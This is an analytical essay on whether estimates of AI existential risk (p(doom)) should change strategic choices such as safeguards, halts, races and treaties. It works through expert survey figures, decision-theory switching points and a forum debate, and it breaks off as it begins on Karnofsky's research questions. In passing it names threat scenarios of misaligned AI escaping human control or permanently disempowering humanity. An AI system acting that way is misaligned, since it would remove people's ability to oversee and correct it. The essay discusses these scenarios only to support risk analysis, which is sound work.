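# Do Estimates of AI Risk Change Strategic Decisions, or Only Research Priorities?

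## What the estimates measure and which decisions are in dispute

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction or a similarly bad and permanent outcome. AI researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have published estimates ranging from a small fraction of one percent to near certainty. The term reached the mainstream in September 2026, after a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, as Harford recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). People disagree about what these estimates are useful for.

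Suppose a minister has two advisers, one who puts p(doom) at 5% and another who puts it at 40%. They might still both recommend more safety research, tests before release and talks with rival states. Or the 5% adviser might want to keep pace with a rival while the 40% adviser wants everyone to stop. Whether the gap matters depends on what the two numbers refer to and on which decision the minister faces.

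*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions.

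### What counts as doom

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call harm "catastrophic" if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but recovery is possible, and "existential" if humanity could never recover its full potential. By their definitions, the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, was catastrophic but not existential.

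*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides existential outcomes into three. Extinction means no living humans remain. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but can never rebuild enough for a viable civilisation. Under permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have lost any real influence over where civilisation goes and any realistic way of regaining that influence. Evidence for one outcome doesn't carry over to another. For example, a process that could wreck global institutions would need a further mechanism to kill scattered populations everywhere.

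Their accounting of the probabilities shows how much a single figure can hide. In slightly simplified notation, let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. Let Q be the probability that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes if C happens. Let G be the probability of reaching one of those outcomes without any such catastrophe, for instance through a slow handover of decisions to machines. Then

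P(existential catastrophe) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + G

Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers here, so these are invented. Suppose both of the minister's advisers put P(C) at 10% and Q at 80%, which adds two percentage points to each total. If one adviser puts G at 3% and the other puts it at 38%, their totals are 5% and 40%, even though they agree completely about sudden disasters. They disagree only about how likely people are to gradually give up control. The two totals might not even reflect a disagreement, since one person could put extinction alone at 5% and any of the three outcomes at 40%.

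Public discussion mostly skips these distinctions. Some speakers use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, as Scribner notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Sources also describe the same person's estimate differently. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 10% to 25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome". Two days later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gave Amodei's figure as a 25% chance of human extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) presents a list of experts' estimates as the risk of extinction from losing control of a superintelligent system, but its footnote defines p(doom) as covering "existentially catastrophic outcomes" in general, which is a much wider class.

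Some warnings include no number. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a co-creator of the training technique that made ChatGPT possible, as saying there is "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The headline refers to extinction, but people could survive a loss of control.

### Current figures, with their dates and conditions

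The clearest way to avoid the ambiguity of "doom" is to ask about an event that an observer could check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) does this. It reports Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The question concerned a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (more than 800 million people at today's population) within five years.

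Respondents answered under two assumptions about how far AI will advance by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The answers are conditional forecasts, meaning that each probability assumes the given scenario occurs.

The same institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) in September 2026, a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models instead of people. At launch, each forecast was the unweighted median of four leading models' answers. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits a probability with a short rationale, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The table compares the launch figures with the medians for the LEAP experts.

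| AI-caused catastrophe killing about 10% of people or more | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, four AI models, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' unconditional estimate ranges from 0.3% to 5% depending on the date. The estimated risk also varies with the assumed pace of progress, by a factor of five for 2050 and 2100 and by a factor of more than twelve for 2030. So an adviser who says 1% and one who says 10% could both be quoting the median expert in the rapid scenario, but for different dates.

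The AI models' figure for 2050 is about three times the experts', but individual models differ. Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The dashboard updates weekly, which is presumably why Harford, writing after the launch, reports a 2050 figure below 5%. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark. That is some reason to take the models' estimates seriously, but nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050.

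None of these figures is strictly a p(doom). The LEAP number could overstate the existential risk, because the survivors of a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might be able to rebuild. It could also understate the risk, because a permanent loss of human control with few deaths wouldn't count. AIRO has a separate question on AI-enabled disempowerment. LEAP has a related question on authoritarian government, where the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two more of the world's ten largest economies will have turned authoritarian by 2040.

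Personal estimates are far more scattered. Scribner's collection runs from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, recently said 10% to 20%, and told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". These people were not all answering the same question with the same deadline, so much of the spread may come from the wording, but nobody can tell how much from the numbers alone.

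Probabilities are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. The LEAP experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. They gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. By comparison, cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI cost nearly $21 billion in 2025 alone. The 21.5% figure is not a p(doom), though a hurried reader could easily take it for one in Scribner's article on how AI could kill us all, which includes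 it in a chart. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the cut-offs could push individual risks above or below 10%.

In their study, unlike most others, experts estimated each risk both with and without countermeasures. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. With "pragmatic mitigations", only five stayed above 10%, although all 24 stayed above 5%.

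An ordinary p(doom) combines the two cases because it includes the speaker's guess about what everyone else will do. An adviser who expects governments to sign a strict treaty may say 5% for that reason, and the minister would then be wrong to treat the 5% as a reason not to sign. Likewise, part of the other adviser's 40% may reflect pessimism about politics rather than about the technology.

### The threat scenario behind a number

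A threat scenario describes a way AI could cause a catastrophe. Grey and Segerie sort these scenarios by cause. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example to build a biological weapon. In misalignment, a system pursues goals that its makers didn't intend. Systemic risks arise as AI spreads through economies and institutions, where it can concentrate power or make people dependent even if no single system misbehaves. Such categories overlap in practice. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", so adding up their 24 probabilities wouldn't give a valid total.

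The Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios That Researchers Say Could Put Humanity* (2026) reports that debate over the scenarios' plausibility intensified in September 2026, after several executives endorsed slowing AI development for safety reasons. Forecasters' views depend on the size of the event. For the smaller disasters in the LEAP survey, they most often expected cyberattacks or AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems, with deliberate human weaponisation of AI ranked lower. This order may not hold for extinction.

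Harford retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about strategists at a large mainframe maker. They had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but had not thought seriously about whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even with a perfect forecast of the total, they would not have known what to build. A p(doom) without a scenario is incomplete in the same way. Two advisers who both say 20% will want quite different measures if one is thinking of engineered pandemics and the other of AI systems that escape human control.

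### The decisions in dispute

People who argue about whether the estimates matter often have different decisions in mind; one may be thinking of a research grant and another of a treaty. These decisions fall into five levels that should be considered separately.

- Whether AI risk deserves attention at all. One in a billion and 5% plainly point to different answers. With 5% and 40% that is much less clear.
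- Which research to fund. This is a matter of research priorities, meaning which questions and safety methods get researchers' time and money. The division of the risk among scenarios may count for more than its total, since a funder worried about misuse will back different work from one worried about misalignment.
- Which safeguards a given model needs. Developers can tie these to capability thresholds, levels of tested ability that trigger required protections. The estimate they need covers one system and particular kinds of harm, often over months, and no general p(doom) contains it.
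- Whether to release that model. The same narrow estimate bears on the choice, but so does what the world loses by waiting and what rivals have already put out.
- Whether a company or a state should slow down, race or seek a treaty. These are strategic decisions in the full sense, high-level choices about how AI develops and who governs it. They call for at least two estimates, the risk if the measure goes ahead and the risk if it doesn't, and the answer may depend on what competitors do in each case.

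Much of the disagreement concerns moderate estimates, from a few percent to about one half, which include those of both the minister's advisers. Some people hold that the right strategy is the same at 5% as at 50%, so the estimates mainly help researchers decide what to work on. Others hold that decisions about funding, pauses, races and releases all depend on the estimates. A third group holds that the estimates are too unreliable to guide any policy. *Why They Disagree (2025)*, an analysis of the arguments people give about AI risk, records the strictest form of this view, which is that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism, so assigning one to AI doom is a mistake from the start.

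## Decision theory on when a probability can change a choice

Decision theory studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its standard rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the minister whose advisers put p(doom) at 5% and 40%, the disagreement affects the choice only if the best option at 5% is different from the best option at 40%.

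### The switching point

Let L be the loss from a catastrophe and p its probability if the minister does nothing. A measure that costs C removes a fraction f of the risk, so the probability falls to (1 − f)p. Doing nothing has an expected loss of pL. With the measure, the minister pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of (1 − f)pL. The measure is worth taking when

C + (1 − f)pL < pL

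Subtracting (1 − f)pL from both sides leaves C < fpL, which is the same as

p > C / (fL)

A safeguard is worth adopting when the probability of the loss exceeds C/(fL), where C is the safeguard's cost, f is the fraction of the risk it removes, and L is the size of the loss. For a safeguard that costs 1 and halves the risk of losing 100, this switching point is 1/50, or 2%. An adviser who puts the probability at 3% and one who puts it at 90% should both want the safeguard, because both estimates are above 2%. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have calculated cut-offs of this general kind for AI.

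If a measure takes almost no money or effort, the probability at which it becomes worth taking is so low that nobody needs an estimate. *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, gives the example of turning off the lights when leaving a room. Estimates matter more when a choice involves tradeoffs or scarce resources, and the paper's examples include the launch of advanced AI.

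People who agree on p can also disagree about the measure because they value the loss differently. Published values for preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity, according to Barrett (2017), *Value of GCR Information* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). For a measure that costs $1 billion and removes half the risk, the switching point is 20% if the loss is $10 billion and 0.02% if the loss is $10 trillion. If the loss is infinite, the switching point is zero, so any probability above zero would justify any finite cost.

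Medicine has a similar formula. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out that a doctor who is unsure whether a patient is ill should treat if the probability of illness is above H/(H + B), where H is the harm treatment does to a healthy patient and B is its net benefit to a sick one. In the minister's case, H is C and B is fL − C, so the threshold simplifies to C/(fL).

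Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of testing first, which produces two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the upper one. The test is worth its costs and risks only between the two. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, extended the approach to treatments that sometimes fail, a possibility that f roughly accounts for here.

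*The threshold model revisited* explains that the classic medical model counts a disease's bad outcomes twice when the definition of the disease already includes them. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If p is the probability that someone builds a misaligned system, L has to be the average loss from such a system, including the cases where nothing terrible follows. If p is the probability of extinction, L is the full loss from extinction, and discounting L again for the cases that end well would understate the danger.

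### A worked example with three options

Suppose the minister can do nothing, adopt the safeguard, or halt development. The loss L is 100. The safeguard costs 1 and removes half the risk, while a halt costs 9 and removes nine tenths. Each figure in the table is an option's cost plus the expected loss that remains, so lower is better.

| Probability of catastrophe | Do nothing | Safeguard | Halt | Best option |
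|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.5 | 9.1 | Do nothing |
| 5% | 5 | 3.5 | 9.5 | Safeguard |
| 15% | 15 | 8.5 | 10.5 | Safeguard |
| 20% | 20 | 11 | 11 | Safeguard and halt tie |
| 40% | 40 | 21 | 13 | Halt |

Doing nothing is best if the probability is below 2%, the safeguard from 2% to 20%, and the halt above 20%. An adviser who says 5% and one who says 15% would both recommend the safeguard, even though the second estimate is three times the first. Of the minister's actual advisers, the one at 5% recommends the safeguard and the one at 40% recommends the halt.

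The formula puts the halt's switching point at 9/90, or 10%, because it compares the halt with doing nothing. But at 10% the safeguard is still better, with a total of 6 against the halt's 10. The halt costs 8 more than the safeguard and removes 90% of the original risk instead of 50%. That extra reduction is worth 40p, which exceeds 8 only when p is above 20%. An advocate who compares a drastic measure only with doing nothing will therefore recommend it at too low a probability.

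### What it is worth to settle a disagreement

Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, explained how to calculate the value of information in *Information Value Theory* (1966). That value is how much better a decision-maker can expect a decision to turn out if they learn the answer to an uncertain question before choosing. Information that would not change the choice has no value for that decision.

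Suppose the minister thinks two advisers are equally likely to be right about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Nobody can look up the true probability, so an adviser is "right" here if a good enough study would persuade both advisers to accept that adviser's figure.

If the figures are 5% and 15%, the minister starts from their average, 10%, and picks the safeguard, with an expected total of 6. After the study, the minister still picks the safeguard, whichever figure is right. The two possible totals, 3.5 and 8.5, also average 6, so the study is worth 0.

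If the two possible findings are 5% and 40%, each equally likely, the average is 22.5% and the minister starts out favouring the halt, with a total of 11.25. A finding of 40% confirms that choice. After a finding of 5%, the minister switches to the safeguard, which lowers the total from 9.5 to 3.5 and saves 6. Since the chance of that finding is one half, the study is worth 3, or three times the price of the safeguard. The study has value only because it might show that the risk is low enough to avoid an expensive halt.

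Real studies are less conclusive. One that reports the right figure 80% of the time would be worth 1.6 to the minister. One that is right 55% of the time would be worth nothing, because even a report of 5% would only lower the minister's estimate to about 21%, where the halt is still best. A National Academies text on the threshold approach gives a similar medical example, in which a patient's probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Many physicians would decide against using the test for diagnosis because it changes the probability so little. It can't affect the decision of a doctor who would treat at either probability.

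Information that would change the choice can still be worth little. The best option changes between 19% and 21%, but the safeguard and the halt are almost equally good near the switching point. If 19% and 21% are equally likely to be correct, learning which one is correct is worth 0.2.

Barrett applied the theory to asteroids, comets and nuclear war, and concluded that research is generally most valuable when it has a substantial chance of informing a choice between ways of reducing risk. To avoid putting a price on lives, Barrett ranks options by risk reduction per dollar. By that measure, unlike the standard one, research can have some value even when the best option stays the same.

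Forecasters sometimes use "value of information" in another sense. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) use it to mean the expected change in belief. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds about AI risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how far each question's answer would shift their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. But an answer that moved the minister from 5% to 15% would score well without changing the decision. To find out which of the 75 questions matter to a government, someone would have to add the government's options and their costs.

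### The level of risk and the reduction in risk

The condition for taking a measure can also be written as (fp) × L > C, where fp is the risk reduction, the number of percentage points by which the measure lowers the probability of catastrophe. Cutting a 90% risk by a millionth of its value gives a far smaller reduction than halving a 2% risk.

*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) adapts Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet in return for a vast reward that he almost certainly can't deliver. In Thornley's version, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell, and the stranger offers to fix the coin. The 50% probability of hell is no reason to pay him, because he is so unlikely to have any influence over the result. Thornley is responding to people who say that AI safety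 can't be a Pascal's mugging because p(doom) is high. They need to argue instead that the person deciding has a reasonable chance of averting the catastrophe.

Thornley thinks that individuals have such a chance, since almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. A commenter on Thornley's post replies that people usually argue about what society or the US government should do, and that a government facing a high risk can presumably do something about it. Thornley accepts this as uncontroversial. The assumption is much safer for a government than for one researcher, but it gives little indication of how much a government could reduce the risk.

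Another commenter observes that tiny contributions can add up. If 10,000 researchers together lowered the risk by one percentage point, the average contribution would be one in a million. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* notes that people routinely insure against risks of that size. But the next researcher would probably contribute less than the average. A comment on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* argues that going from 1,000 people to 500 would cut the chance of averting disaster by much less than half. Some well-meant work could also raise the risk, for instance by speeding up development. In that case f is negative, and no value of p justifies the work.

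So far f has been the same at every level of risk. It may not be. Many people picture the relation between effort and success as a logistic curve, which is S-shaped: extra effort does little at first, then a lot, then little again. One gets such a curve by assuming that safety work has to reach a certain standard, that nobody knows exactly where the standard lies, and that the likeliest positions cluster around a middle value. If x is the amount of effort, the probability of catastrophe is

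p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − m)))

where m is the effort at which the risk is one half and k sets the steepness. The slope of this curve is −kp(1 − p), so a small extra effort lowers the risk by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). That quantity is 0.0099 when the risk is 1%, 0.09 when it is 10% or 90%, and 0.25 when it is 50%. The same bit of work achieves about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%.

*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) describes the log-odds of a probability, log(p/(1 − p)), as a scale that stretches out the probabilities near zero and one. On a logistic curve, a given effort always moves the log-odds by the same amount. If that effort halves the odds of catastrophe, someone who starts at 50% ends at 33%, someone who starts at 5% ends at 2.6%, and someone who starts at 99% ends at 98%. All three agree on how much the work changes the odds, but the first expects it to lower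 the probability of catastrophe by about 17 percentage points, while the other two expect less than 3.

On this picture, a small measure has two switching points instead of one. If its cost means that p(1 − p) must exceed 0.09, it is worth taking when p is between 10% and 90%. Below that range there is too little risk to remove, and above it the measure barely reduces the risk. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* attributes a view like this to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks humanity is at the bad end of a logistic curve, where any single improvement does little good. A large measure can still help there. Starting from 99%, the first halving of the odds removes one percentage point of risk, but the seventh removes 17. A very high estimate can therefore be a reason to favour large measures over small ones, if the large ones are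 feasible.

Nobody has measured the curve for AI safety, and it may have another shape. The same comment on careers suggests that each doubling of effort might remove a fixed percentage of the risk. Then f is constant, and the benefit of a doubling grows in proportion to p, up to 100%. Under both assumptions, extra work becomes more valuable as p rises to 50%. Going from 5% to 50% makes it about five times as valuable on the logistic curve and ten times as valuable under the fixed percentage. Above 50%, further increases in p reduce the value of extra work on the logistic curve but still raise it under the fixed percentage.

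### When a higher risk makes the future worth less

All of these calculations hold L fixed. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that L may shrink as the risk grows. Much of the loss from extinction is the loss of future centuries, and if every century is dangerous, humanity can expect fewer of them.

The argument starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, which Thorstad calls the Simple Model. Every century of human existence has the same value v, and every century carries the same probability r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

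V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

This comes to four centuries' worth of value if r is 20%, and 999 if r is 0.1%.

Now suppose an action lowers this century's risk from r to (1 − f)r and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it brings v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything after, which add up to v/r. The action is therefore worth

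fr × v/r = fv

and r has cancelled out. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. The appendix to *High risk, low reward* gets the same answer by subtracting the value of the world without the action from its value with it. In terms of the switching point, L has become v/r, and the condition for acting is fv > C. Advisers who disagree only about r would have nothing to argue about.

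The cancellation depends on five assumptions: the value of a century stays constant, the risk per century stays constant, extinction is the only kind of existential catastrophe, the action affects only this century, and it removes the same fraction of the risk whether the risk is high or low. If the action removes one percentage point of risk, it is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2% as when it is 20%. The table uses Thorstad's formulas to give the value of an action that removes a tenth of the risk, measured in centuries at today's level of value.

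| Assumption | Risk of 0.2% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Each century adds v to the value of the one before | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| The action lowers the risk in every future century | 56 | 5.6 | 0.56 |
| Risk drops to 0.1% after two centuries | 0.2 | 2 | 16 |

If later centuries are more valuable than earlier ones, or if an action to reduce existential risk has lasting effects, a higher risk makes the action less valuable. Thorstad uses this to argue against people who believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically important.

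The last row reverses the pattern. It assumes what Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls a "time of perils", a dangerous period that gives way to lasting safety. (For the 20% case the running text of the paper's penultimate draft says 160 centuries, but its formula and table both give 16.) If the period lasts N centuries, including this one, the main part of the action's value is

f × r(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

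where V_safe is the value of the future once the danger has passed. When N is 1, the value simply rises in proportion to r. When N is 2 it is proportional to r(1 − r), the same expression as for the logistic curve but for an unrelated reason: a higher r means more risk to remove now and a lower chance of getting through the next century. With five dangerous centuries, the value is greatest at a risk of 20% and falls after that. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% daily chance of death for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. Surviving today is worth a great deal to the first person, but the second is very unlikely to see the end of the year whatever happens today.

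Thorstad doubts that a short time of perils is coming. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds their accounts too thin to support the enormous fall in risk that the argument needs. In a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while the people most worried about extinction blame new technology. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) accepts that reducing one risk isn't enough if others remain, and considers whether settling space could end the dangerous period.

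The most important passage for AI is a footnote in which Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI itself ends the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. Many people who give a high p(doom) hold a similar view, that the transition to advanced AI is dangerous but a civilisation that gets through it will be much safer. On that view, N is about 1 and the invariance result doesn't apply.

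The risk r also differs from p(doom) because it covers every cause of extinction. Suppose AI contributes a risk a in each century and everything else contributes b. Ignoring the small overlap between them, removing a fraction f of this century's AI risk is worth fv × a/(a + b). If b is 5%, this is 0.5fv for an adviser who puts a at 5% and 0.89fv for one who puts it at 40%. The AI estimate cancels out completely only if AI is the sole danger. In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck make a broader point about conventional cost-benefit analysis. According to the American Economic Association's summary, they argue that governments should consider all potential catastrophes together, because each is a background risk that affects which other risks are worth taking.

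A minister who cares mainly about people alive today can largely ignore the Simple Model. The number of people extinction would kill this century doesn't depend on how dangerous later centuries are, so L stays roughly fixed and a higher p makes any given proportional cut in risk more valuable. *High risk, low reward* also allows for this, noting that some measures may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today.

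### The same probabilities with different options

In the worked example, probabilities of 5% and 15% led to the same choice, while 5% and 40% led to different ones. Changing only the cost of the halt can reverse either result. If the halt costs 5 instead of 9, it becomes a better choice than the safeguard above 10%, so advisers with estimates of 5% and 15% disagree about what to do. If it costs 25, it becomes the better choice only above 60%, so advisers with estimates of 5% and 40% both recommend the safeguard.

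The effectiveness of the halt matters just as much, and it may depend on other countries. Suppose the halt still costs 9 but removes only a fifth of the risk because a rival country continues. At 40%, its total is 41, which is worse than doing nothing. The safeguard is then the best option at every probability above 2%, so advisers at 5% and 95% would both choose it. If the rival would join the halt, the original figures apply and advisers at 5% and 40% disagree again.

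*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this interaction between a state that is ahead in the race to superintelligence and one that is behind. Each state has a threshold for how bad a loss of control would have to be before it would pause if the other also paused. The thresholds vary with the gap in capabilities. In one of the model's four situations, a "trust game", both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that if it pauses, the other will keep racing despite the risk and win. They could therefore race even if their estimates of the danger were identical.

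The width of a range of probabilities does not by itself determine whether the range matters to a decision. Anyone who claims that all estimates from 1% to 99% lead to the same priorities has to specify the available options, what they cost and how much risk each would remove.

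## The dispute over whether strategy is the same at 1% and at 99%

The pseudonymous writer harsimony argued on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI risk, that finding out where p(doom) lies between 1% and 99% "doesn't change priorities much". Mo Putera quotes the line in *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a question posted on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose donors have funded a lot of AI safety research. The argument and the replies to it are short forum posts, but they contain most of the reasons people still give on each side.

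### The case for one strategy

harsimony's argument starts from the view that p(doom) is plausibly above 1%. An existential catastrophe this century from nuclear war, a pandemic or any other source seems less likely than that to harsimony. So AI already ranks first among existential risks at 1%, and it can't rank any higher at 99%.

The next step in the argument is about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Whatever the level of risk, people probably need to try as many alignment projects as possible, and quickly, so neither the list of projects nor the resources for them would change much. harsimony challenges readers who disagree to name a project they would definitely exclude if p(doom) were 1% to 10% but include if it were 90% to 99%, or the other way round.

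The challenge is hard to meet if "project" means a piece of alignment research. A funder can pay one team to study the inner workings of AI models and another to test them for dangerous abilities. As long as it has enough money for everything worth doing, the probability doesn't change what it funds. But a government can't both race and halt. In the minister's example from the previous section, a halt is the best option at 40% and the worst at 5%, so it meets the challenge if halts count as projects.

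One commenter pointed out that the largest risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on, because a donor also has to consider how much difference the money would make. harsimony agreed, and knew of no research that directly estimates how much different projects reduce p(doom).

In another forum discussion, someone asked what anybody would do differently if an asteroid had a 10% chance of hitting Earth rather than a 1% chance. The reply was that AI isn't the only danger, so someone who puts AI at 1% over the next ten years and pandemics at 10% should divide their effort differently from someone with those figures reversed. The argument for one strategy avoids this problem only if we assume that every other risk is below 1%.

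It also matters which years the 1% covers. A commenter asked whether harsimony meant the next ten years or the next eighty, and whether the true figure might be closer to 0.1%. In response, harsimony retreated to the weaker claim that "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" probably isn't important. The median LEAP expert gave 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, which is below harsimony's 1% line, and 2% for one by 2050, which is above it.

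But the range from 1% to 99% covers almost two orders of magnitude, so the weaker claim doesn't support the original one. The minister's advisers, at 5% and 40%, differ by a factor of eight, nearly an order of magnitude. Comparing risks by order of magnitude also understates differences near the top of the scale. A risk of 99% is only about twice a risk of 50%, but it leaves a 1% chance of survival instead of 50%.

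### Racing and the value of a trusted number

Putera attributes the main reply to Carl Shulman, who works on setting priorities and reports the opposite experience. Shulman says robust and widely credible estimates of these risks would be worth more than billions of dollars spent on reducing them. Such estimates help determine the budgets for different causes and the standard a project must meet to get funded. They also affect how much accident risk companies and governments accept, how long they delay a release for safety tests, and whether researchers bother to prepare in advance.

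Shulman thinks it matters even more that the values can determine whether an action helps or harms. His example is a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Whether a country should race depends on how the danger of an accident compares with the danger of someone else getting AGI first and using it badly.

Shulman gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the minister counts an accident as a loss of 100 and a rival finishing first as a loss of 20. Let p be the probability of an accident if the minister's country races. Going slowly halves that probability but gives the rival a 25% chance of finishing first. The expected loss is then 100p from racing and 50p + 5 from going slowly. Racing is better only if p is below 10%, so the adviser who estimates 5% would race and the one who estimates 40% would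 not. If the rival's hasty system could cause the same accident, the threshold rises to about 12%.

The minister's opinion of the rival matters just as much. If the rival's victory would be a loss of 100 instead of 20, racing is better up to 50%. If the loss would be only 4, racing is better only up to 2%. Two people with the same p(doom) can therefore disagree about racing because one fears the rival more.

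It surprised harsimony that anyone would give up billions of dollars of risk reduction to learn that p(doom) was, say, 10%, and harsimony suggested that the two of them might mean different things by the term. Shulman's condition that the values be widely credible may partly explain why the amount is so large. The minister can use a figure that no one else trusts to decide whether to propose a joint slowdown, but the rival's government might accept the proposal if it trusts the figure too.

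harsimony thinks any risk estimate above 1% is enough to decide which actions help, because in a perfect world everyone who builds or regulates AI would already be very careful at 1%. In the racing example, though, a country that puts the risk at 1% expects to lose 1 by racing and 5.5 by going slowly. Caution is better at 1% only if rivals are cautious too, or if their victory would do little harm. A perfect world might meet one of these conditions, but Shulman was asking about a world with rivals.

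According to harsimony, knowing how far people can change p(doom) is more useful than knowing its level. The example given contains a mistake. harsimony writes that if survival depends on a single hard step, lowering the risk from 10% to 1% and lowering it from 99% to 90% both make the future ten times as valuable in expectation. Only the second does, because it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%, which makes the future only 1.1 times as valuable.

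Both changes add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, so they are worth the same amount. But the example is unusually symmetrical. On the logistic curve from the previous section, the effort needed for either change would lower a 50% risk by 42 points, so the effect of the same effort depends on the starting risk.

Another commenter sided with harsimony and compared humanity to the driver of a car rolling towards a cliff with failed brakes. The commenter argued that the time left matters a great deal, because a driver with ten days can try more than a driver with one minute. The exact chance of dying in the fall doesn't matter, as long as everyone agrees it's large enough to worry about. This argument is convincing if the car is already rolling and the driver has nothing to lose by trying. But a government deciding whether to allow a more powerful AI system is still choosing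 whether to get into the car, and it has to give something up if it stays out.

### Karnofsky's two strategies

One reply to harsimony mainly quotes a passage from *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022) by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky lists questions whose answers could show funders how to spend a lot more money productively. The first is how difficult alignment will be.

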